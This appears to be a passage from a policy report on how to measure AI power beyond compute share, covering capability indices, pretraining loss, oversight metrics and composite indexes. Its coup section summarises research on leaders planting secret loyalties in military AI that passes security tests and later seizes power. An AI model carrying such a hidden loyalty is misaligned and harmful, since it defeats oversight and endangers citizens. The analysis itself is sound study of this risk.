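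Legal authority has limits too, and that of the United States over chips in foreign data centers partly depends on its position in the chip industry. It can regulate those chips largely because American companies design them. Governments also affect how much compute their countries get. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay in starting up a 100-megawatt American data center would cost more than $500 million over the center's life. Such a delay would also move the United States from the top two to fifth in their ranking of the most competitive countries for data centers.

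### Who controls the AI within a country?

A national compute share treats a country as one actor, although people within it may be competing for power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that a very small group, or just one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse to take part. A president or general could avoid this problem by replacing them with AI systems that obey only one person, and might be able to order the replacement without owning any chips.

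The leader of an AI company could instead build a secret loyalty into its AI systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the example of autonomous military robots that pass security tests but later carry out a coup. In that case the army would supply the hardware, and the leader would need only enough control over training to plant the loyalty.

A few people might also have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, developing weapons or hacking. Forethought therefore thinks leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are most likely to stage such a coup.

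Suppose two countries each have 40 percent of the world's compute. In one, military AI refuses illegal orders and several independent bodies can inspect it. In the other, military AI obeys only the president. The second country's president has far more power over fellow citizens, despite the equal compute shares. To see this difference, an analyst would have to know who can give the AI orders and who can check what it does.

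Exclusive access may not last long. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, predicts that capabilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos will spread to other developers and eventually to open models. But it also argues that this spread could make some coups easier, because a smaller group could disrupt important digital systems at a critical moment. Both arguments are about what AI might make possible, and no AI-enabled coup is on record to test them against.

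### Face recognition and protest in China

There is better evidence that AI can help a government keep power it already has. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether face recognition helps Chinese police prevent unrest. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of what local governments bought.

Police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. Places that had bought a lot might still have more protests, because protests were the reason they bought it. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police can't control. They identified the local weather conditions that made unrest more likely when it was also happening elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether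 those conditions had less effect where the police already had more face recognition. In simplified form, their model is

unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × W + β₃ × (W × AI) + α + γ + ε

Here AI is the amount of face recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter, and W is how much the weather favored unrest. As before, α and γ remove differences between periods and places, and ε is the error. Unrest, AI and W are measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each one typically varies.

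The team estimated that, with an average amount of face recognition, weather one standard deviation more favorable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations (β₂). One standard deviation more face recognition reduced that effect by 0.23 (β₃), or a quarter, to 0.69. Where police had bought both face recognition and high-resolution cameras, the corresponding reduction was more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

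The main estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval for β₃ running from about −0.45 to almost zero. But AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run or more technologically advanced local governments. Censorship could have hidden some unrest from the news reports, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

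Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new officers worked at desks. This suggests that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs to keep order, though these changes fall far short of an army that obeys one person.

The purchases also helped the companies that sold the technology. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products (an increase of 48.6 percent) and was about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI can strengthen an autocratic government whose spending then produces more AI, though they don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. A national compute share would not reflect most of these effects, because face recognition needs far less compute than a frontier language model and its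 effect on unrest depended on cameras and on which agency bought it.

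## Which other measures show what compute share misses?

A developer's chip count doesn't show how good its models are, how efficiently it trained them, what it hasn't released, what it uses its chips for or who relies on it. Other measures fill some of these gaps, though most were designed to track safety or the pace of AI progress rather than power.

### Capability scores

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the Rosetta Stone scale, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied for first, with Fable 5.2 at 174. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October.

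The length of that 8-point gap in months depends on how it is measured. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best score rises by 16.6 points a year. At that rate, 8 points take almost six months. But in August Anthropic released a model that scores 166, and in November it released one that scores 174, so measured by release dates, Google was only three months behind.

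The scores also have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.2 an interval of 149 to 157, a range equal to about six months of progress. It overlaps with the intervals for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so at the end of 2025 the index couldn't show which of the three companies was ahead. Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the best Chinese models at the time, was clearly behind Gemini 3 Pro, with an interval of 142 to 147 against 152 to 158. The index is therefore most reliable for comparing the United States with China, and compute share also ranks those two countries clearly.

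Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By late October, Fable 5.1's score had risen to 166, a change as large as Astra's original lead.

A single score can also hide differences that matter for power. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, compared with an average of four months on the overall index. The cybersecurity figure is more relevant to a government worried about cyberattacks.

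High scores don't guarantee good work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two have nearly the same score on the index.

Any index of this kind needs a steady supply of harder tests. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, and that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent five years later. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

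### Task length and judgment

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, has no maximum, but METR can measure it only with tasks that are long enough. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. For the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

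Even the 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had estimated how long a person would take instead of timing anyone. Opus 4.6 also succeeded at so many of the tasks that METR could learn little from the failures about where its limit was. Longer tasks would help, but timing people on a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive.

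Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) presents METR's results after it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

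Extra chips help most with problems whose answers a program can check. A developer whose models have better judgment might therefore keep an advantage that a competitor can't remove by buying more chips.

A ratio of time horizons can also be misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A leader with ten times its rival's time horizon could be slightly or far ahead, depending on where their models' time horizons fall on the scale.

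### Pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that reflects efficiency as well as compute. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and wants developers to compare their models' perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and there are n tokens in the test, then

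L = −(1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ), and perplexity = e^L

where L is the pretraining loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, because it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. Loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7) and had fallen to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1) when models began solving open problems in mathematics.

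Loss depends on effective compute, so a developer that doubles its efficiency lowers its loss as much as one that doubles its raw compute. A chip count would miss the efficiency gain. A commentator quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. But loss alone doesn't show how much of an improvement came from efficiency and how much from raw compute.

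Kaplan pointed out in December that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. The table gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
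| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher, which is roughly a year of progress at the frontier's usual rate. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the similar gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Ranking o3 and GPT-4.5 by loss puts them in the wrong order. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

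Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although Epoch AI's index rose by 26 points. Loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, so it may now track OpenAI's progress better than it did in 2024 or 2025. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artifact of how the company measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test data.

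Outsiders have tested the measure on open-weight models. Ivanov calculated the perplexity of the base models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted the equation

score = a + b × loss + c × date

The coefficient c measures how much newer models improve at the same loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points a year, about half of the best open-weight models' improvement of 13.3 points a year (the 95 percent interval for this share is 35 to 75 percent). The result was similar whether the test used code, web pages or other text. Loss therefore captured about half of these models' progress, though the share could differ for closed models.

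Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change a model's measured loss without changing what the model can do, for instance by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but might be extremely capable. A company would want its loss to look high if it were subject to a limit, and low if it were trying to impress investors.

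Pachocki proposed common limits on loss that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI well enough. Kaplan thinks a limit on loss alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Larsen and colleagues add that developers might keep discovering better methods without using them. Someone could steal those methods, or a developer could suddenly use them all if the limit ended. Neither the developer's loss nor its chip count would have revealed this advantage beforehand. Larsen and colleagues still consider the proposal worthwhile, especially alongside other limits.

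The most immediate difficulty in comparing power is that OpenAI and Anthropic test their models on different private code. Their results can be used to compare how fast each company's loss has fallen, but not to tell which company's loss is lower. Larsen and colleagues think an independent organization could fairly easily create a shared test. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

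### Models that developers haven't released

Public rankings leave out a developer's unreleased models, which its own researchers may already be using. In November, an internal Anthropic model led Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points on the company's version of the index. If scores on that version rise by 16.6 points a year, the internal model was about five months ahead. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss curve also shows a gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and its next internal model.

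A competitor that matched Fable 5.2 today might therefore still be five months behind Anthropic's best unreleased model. OpenAI has unreleased models as well, so this doesn't mean Anthropic is five months ahead of OpenAI. The gap between a developer's released and unreleased models shrinks whenever it releases its best model and grows again as the next one improves.

Developers can benefit from a model before they release it. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about their work with Mythos Preview, which outsiders could not yet test. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

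Evaluators with access to a company's internal data could measure these hidden leads. METR got such access for its assessment of Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR and that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether important findings depended on the missing information.

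Even with its access, METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Such access also depends on the company's consent. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. If only Anthropic does this, the evaluators will be able to measure its hidden lead but not its competitors'.

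According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, public evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Companies may be more willing to publish numbers that help their case, so a lack of reported progress isn't good evidence that none occurred.

### What the chips and agents are doing

Anthropic published three measures in September 2026: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. It gave an internal snapshot of all three and described its methods so that other developers could use them.

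Campbell reported the best-known result, that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic distinguishes AI that collaborates with people from AI that leads, which makes more consequential decisions, such as what direction the research should take. Two developers might define "leads" differently, so a higher percentage wouldn't necessarily mean more automation.

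Other figures from Anthropic give quite different impressions of the same change. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added in May 2026. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

This kind of measure could still improve a forecast based on compute. By Tadepalli's formula, a developer with 3.5 times its rival's compute and an equally large human staff does research 1.76 times as fast if AI does none of the labor. If AI did 26 percent of the labor at the rival, the developer would be about 2.3 times as fast. This is only a rough indication, because leading 26 percent of projects isn't the same as doing 26 percent of the labor.

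Measuring oversight matters because extra agents give a developer power only if it can control them. A company with a million agents it can't monitor might have less control over events than one with a hundred thousand it can stop and correct.

If every leading developer published its compute allocation, outside analysts would no longer have to guess how much each one uses for research. Anthropic expects its own allocation to change if developers agree to slow down, so regular updates would be more useful than a single disclosure.

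### Users, revenue and dependence

None of these measures shows whether a developer influences other people. User numbers and revenue come closer. OpenAI served about a billion users in 2025, an audience that couldn't be inferred from its 9 percent share of the world's AI compute. But companies choose whom to count as a user, and their counts can miss people who use a model through another company's product, such as Airbnb customers whose questions go to Alibaba's Qwen.

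Revenue gives more weight to heavy use, but it can understate the reach of open-weight models because a cloud company that runs a free model may pay the model's developer little or nothing. Whether customers stay after a price increase is a better test of a seller's power over them than high revenue, since even a seller with high revenue may lose its customers as soon as it raises prices.

Government contracts show which developers a state relies on, although the state may have more power in the relationship than the developer, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Governments also don't publish all their contracts, and military ones are among the most likely to be secret.

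Dependence on a single supplier is closer to what Baldwin meant by power: how much the customer would lose by going without. There is no standard index of dependence on AI suppliers, but a simple version would be

dependence = value of the service per month × months needed to replace it

Suppose two governments each get $10 million of value a month from the same AI company, but one could switch suppliers in a month and the other would need a year. Losing the service would cost the first $10 million and the second $120 million, even if the company uses the same number of chips to serve each. A fuller estimate would also include the cost of switching and the value lost if the replacement were worse.

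AI companies also depend on one another. If Anthropic paid SpaceX the agreed $1.25 billion a month throughout the third quarter, more than a third of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure went to the owner of a competing AI developer. How much power this gives SpaceX depends on how quickly Anthropic could find other chips and how badly SpaceX needs the money.

### What outsiders can check

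The table separates measures with published results from those that are still proposals.

| Measure | Main purpose | Status | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Capability over time | Published regularly | Scores of released models |
| METR's time horizon | Ability to do long tasks alone | Published | Results for released models |
| Pretraining loss | Pace of progress | Published by OpenAI and Anthropic; common limits only proposed | Open-weight models only |
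| Gap between internal and released models | Hidden progress | Occasional disclosures | Little without inside access |
| Anthropic's three measures | Pace and safety | One snapshot from one company | Total compute, roughly; the rest needs disclosure |
| Users and revenue | Business results | Published by many companies | Audited revenue; user counts are harder |
| Government contracts | Public spending | Published in part | Contracts that aren't secret |
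| Dependence on one supplier | Influence over customers | No standard measure | Prices and alternatives, but rarely the cost of switching |

People who want to slow AI down can learn a lot from how loss changes between one company's successive models. But comparing two companies' power requires measures that mean the same thing at both, and so far only the capability scores, revenue and compute come close.

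Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research when it published its measures. Satellite images can reveal a rival's data centers, but they can't show how low an unreleased model's loss is or how much research the model is doing.

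## Can the measures be combined into one index of AI power?

An analyst who wants a single ranking could combine several measures into a composite index. Several groups publish such indexes for countries, and they disagree about how far the United States is ahead of China and whether the gap is growing. These indexes are meant to measure AI "vibrancy", innovation and industrial supply, not power, but an index of AI power would require the same choices about how to combine measures.

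### How three groups keep score

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, explain how Stanford University compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, such as AI patents, private investment and laws about AI. They first put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

scaled value = 100 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The tool scores each indicator from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest. It then averages the indicators within each of eight "pillars" and averages the pillars. Four senior members of the team proposed weights, and the tool uses the median of their proposals. Research and development counts for 28.6 percent of the total, the economy for 22.9, infrastructure for 17.1, and policy and governance for 11.4. Four smaller pillars, including education and public opinion, share the other 20 percent.

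Compute contributes little to a country's score. Supercomputers count for 8.8 percent of it (4.6 for their speed and 4.2 for their number), while academic papers and citations count for 11.8 percent. Publishing a national AI strategy adds 4.4 points as long as some other country doesn't have one, which is nearly as much as a country would gain by going from the least supercomputing power to the most.

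Some of the weights are low because the data are poor. The team thought education was relatively important but gave it little weight because the figures covered some countries much better than others. It gave infrastructure less weight because it had no figures on data centers. It left out the share of businesses that use AI because surveys covered too few countries, so the index has no direct measure of adoption.

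The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), a state institute, produces a similar index with Peking University. The index rates 46 countries on 41 indicators, according to a Chinese newspaper article on its July release (刘, 2026, *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*). The indicators cover basic support, resources and environment, research, industry and applications, and international cooperation. The United States scored 78.44 and China 60.49.

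*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm Rhodium Group, divides AI and the industries around it into eight layers and scores each from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant). Most scores are a market share multiplied by four, so a 98 percent share of the supply of one chip-making tool becomes 3.9. The paper averages the scores within each layer with equal weights but doesn't combine the layers into a total.

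| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

"Other G7+" means the rest of the G7, the whole European Union, and six more economies, including Taiwan and South Korea.

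### Why the results differ

A simple average of Rhodium's eight layers would put China ahead of the United States, 1.7 to 1.3. Averaging only semiconductors, cloud infrastructure, AI models and applications would put the United States ahead, 2.3 to 1.3. Goujon and colleagues chose the longer list because they think the usual focus on chips, cloud and models overstates the United States' position. Raw materials and devices matter much more to a country that wants to build robots than to one that wants to sell software.

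The same problem comes up within each layer. Rhodium's semiconductor score covers manufacturing equipment, materials and fabrication but not chip design, so the United States scores barely higher than China despite its lead in designing AI chips. The score for AI models combines capability with downloads of open-weight models, which helps Chinese developers. Rhodium used downloads because it had no reliable market-share data covering both open and closed models.

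Changing an index's indicators can also change its rankings for past years. In Stanford's 2024 paper, Britain ranked third and India fourth for 2023. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) then streamlined the indicators. According to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China* (2025), the new release ranked Britain sixth and India seventh for 2023. The revision presumably explains the change, since both rankings describe the same year. Stanford had warned that the scores of countries below the top few were so close that small changes in the weights could reorder them.

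Scaling can matter as much as the choice of indicators. Suppose an index of 36 countries includes compute, and the United States has 72 percent of the world total, China has 10 percent, and the lowest country has 0.01 percent. The United States gets 100 under any of three common methods, but China's score varies widely:

| Method | China's compute score |
|---|---|
| Scale the shares directly, as Stanford does | 14 |
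| Take logarithms first | 78 |
| Use each country's rank | 97 |

Logarithms make sense for someone who cares about the quality of a country's best model, because capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. The direct method suits someone who cares about how many AI workers a country can run. Ranks don't show the size of the gap between countries. Another option is to divide by population, which puts Luxembourg first and the United States third in Stanford's 2023 figures.

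Stanford's method also makes each country's score depend on the leader's. If the lowest value is close to zero and the leader doubles its investment, every other country's investment score falls by about half, even if its own investment hasn't changed. China's overall score fell from 40.17 for 2023 to 36.95 for 2024, but that doesn't necessarily mean China declined on any of the underlying measures.

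These choices help explain why the two national indices show opposite trends. ISTIC's gap between the United States and China narrowed from 22 points in 2023 to 20 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. Stanford's two releases put the gap at 30 points for 2023 and 42 for 2024, although some of that increase may come from the new indicators. Each index is also more favorable to its makers' own country. Readers who suspect Stanford of bias can change the weights on its website to see how much they affect the results. Stanford's latest figures are getting old, but an update is due by the end of the year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

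### Adding or multiplying

Stanford adds up its weighted scores, so a country can offset weakness in one area with strength in another. Multiplying the scores makes this much harder. In the invented example below, both methods give compute, models and adoption equal weight. The last column shows the cube root of the product, which returns it to a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Compute | Models | Adoption | Added and averaged | Multiplied |
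|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 80 | 10 | 60 | 42 |
| Country B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Country A scores higher than country B if the parts are added, but lower if they are multiplied. Multiplying treats each part as indispensable, so if nobody in country A used AI, its score would be zero, however many chips it had. Multiplying also gives a country more credit for improving its weakest part. Raising A's adoption from 10 to 20 would lift its multiplied score to 52, enough to overtake B, while raising its compute from 90 to 100 would add less than two points. With addition, either change would add 3.3 points.

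The weights still matter, because in a multiplied index they become exponents:

score = compute^w₁ × models^w₂ × adoption^w₃

The exponents add up to 1. If the exponent is one half for compute and one quarter for each of the other two measures, country A leads again, by 50.5 to 50.

A part is indispensable only if an actor can't do without it and can't get it from someone else. Running AI requires chips, but plenty of companies use chips they don't own. An index that multiplied by owned compute would therefore give OpenAI a score near zero.

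The same question arises for countries with Rhodium's scores. Multiplying the scores for the eight layers and taking the eighth root increases China's lead over the United States from 1.3 times to 2.2 times, mostly because the United States scores only 0.1 in raw materials and in devices. The other G7+ countries get zero because their cloud score rounds to 0.0. Goujon and colleagues think a shortage of raw materials can hold up every layer above, which is an argument for multiplying. But the United States imports much of what it lacks, so its weakness in these layers would hurt it badly only if its suppliers stopped selling. If the United States and the other G7+ countries are combined before multiplying, they lead China by 1.8 to 1.5.

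Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort includes adding and multiplying as special cases, as well as options between them. It gives a weighted average when the elasticity σ is extremely large and multiplies the scores when σ is 1. When σ is 0, only the lowest score counts, so the index would be 10 for country A and 50 for country B. To choose σ, an analyst needs evidence of how easily one measure makes up for another, such as wider adoption for weaker models. That evidence is probably even harder to get than the evidence on AI research.

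### Keeping the measures apart

The alternative is a dashboard, which shows the measures side by side without a total. An analyst can use it to look for actors who lead on several measures. Rhodium's table is close to this format.

A dashboard is enough to rank two actors when one scores at least as high as the other on every measure. That actor will never rank lower in a combined index, whether the index adds or multiplies the scores and whatever positive weights it uses. ISTIC ranks China second in all five of its areas. If the United States is first in all five, changing the weights would change the gap between the two countries but not their order.

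More often, different companies lead on different measures. Google owns far more chips than OpenAI, but OpenAI has a better public model. The dashboard shows that Google is in a better position to rent out chips and that OpenAI has more to offer a customer who wants the most capable model, but it doesn't show which of them has more AI power.

Counting how many measures each actor leads on also produces an index, and a crude one. China leads the United States in five of Rhodium's layers and trails in three. This count treats the American lead of 0.1 in semiconductors as equal to the American lead of 2.2 in cloud infrastructure. If Rhodium had divided cloud infrastructure into three layers and the United States led in each, the count would be five to five.

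Leading on several measures is stronger evidence of power when they measure different things. A developer whose data centers have the most electrical capacity will probably also have the most chips and the highest cloud bill, so those three leads are not much better evidence than one. A developer that leads in compute, capability and the number of customers who would struggle to replace it has an advantage at three separate steps between chips and influence.

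The best argument for an index is that it makes the analyst commit to a formula. With a dashboard, an official who wants tighter export controls can point to China's score for models, and one who wants looser controls can point to its score for cloud infrastructure. Readers also weigh the measures themselves, without stating the weights they use. Averaging the measures can reduce the effect of an error in any one of them, and the index gives researchers a single prediction to check.

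A dashboard is more useful than a single index for deciding what to do. Rhodium's table shows that the American position in semiconductors depends heavily on allies, who score 2.5 on their own. A total would hide this dependence, which a government would need to know about before starting a trade dispute with them. Dahl's objection to adding up power over different matters also applies, because a defense ministry and a cloud company have good reasons to weight the measures differently.

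### Testing an index against outcomes

An index of AI power would be worth building only if it predicted outcomes better than compute share alone. But an index is harder to test fairly than compute share, because its makers can choose among many indicators and weights. Stanford's 2024 tool has more indicators than countries. With that many, someone who could pick any weights, including negative ones, could probably find a set that matched almost any list of past winners. Researchers would need to choose the weights using one group of contests and test them on another.

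Using both sides' scores from before each contest, they would fit

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (S₁ − S₂)

where p is the probability that the first actor gets its way, S₁ and S₂ are the two actors' scores, and b is how much a lead in the score matters. To test a multiplied index, they would use the logarithms of the scores instead. The better formula is the one that gives more accurate probabilities for the second group of contests.

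The most informative contests would be those where the two formulas predict different winners, as they do for countries A and B. When one side leads on every measure, both formulas predict the same winner, and the result can't show which is right. Researchers would also need to fit the weights separately for each kind of contest. If the weights that predict who wins cloud contracts fail to predict who wins arguments over export controls, there is no single quantity for a general index to measure, and a dashboard is the better choice.

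A common rule of thumb is that estimating eight weights requires data on at least 80 contests, and more if the same side nearly always wins. Companies compete for enough contracts to reach that number within a few years, but governments probably don't have enough disputes over AI.
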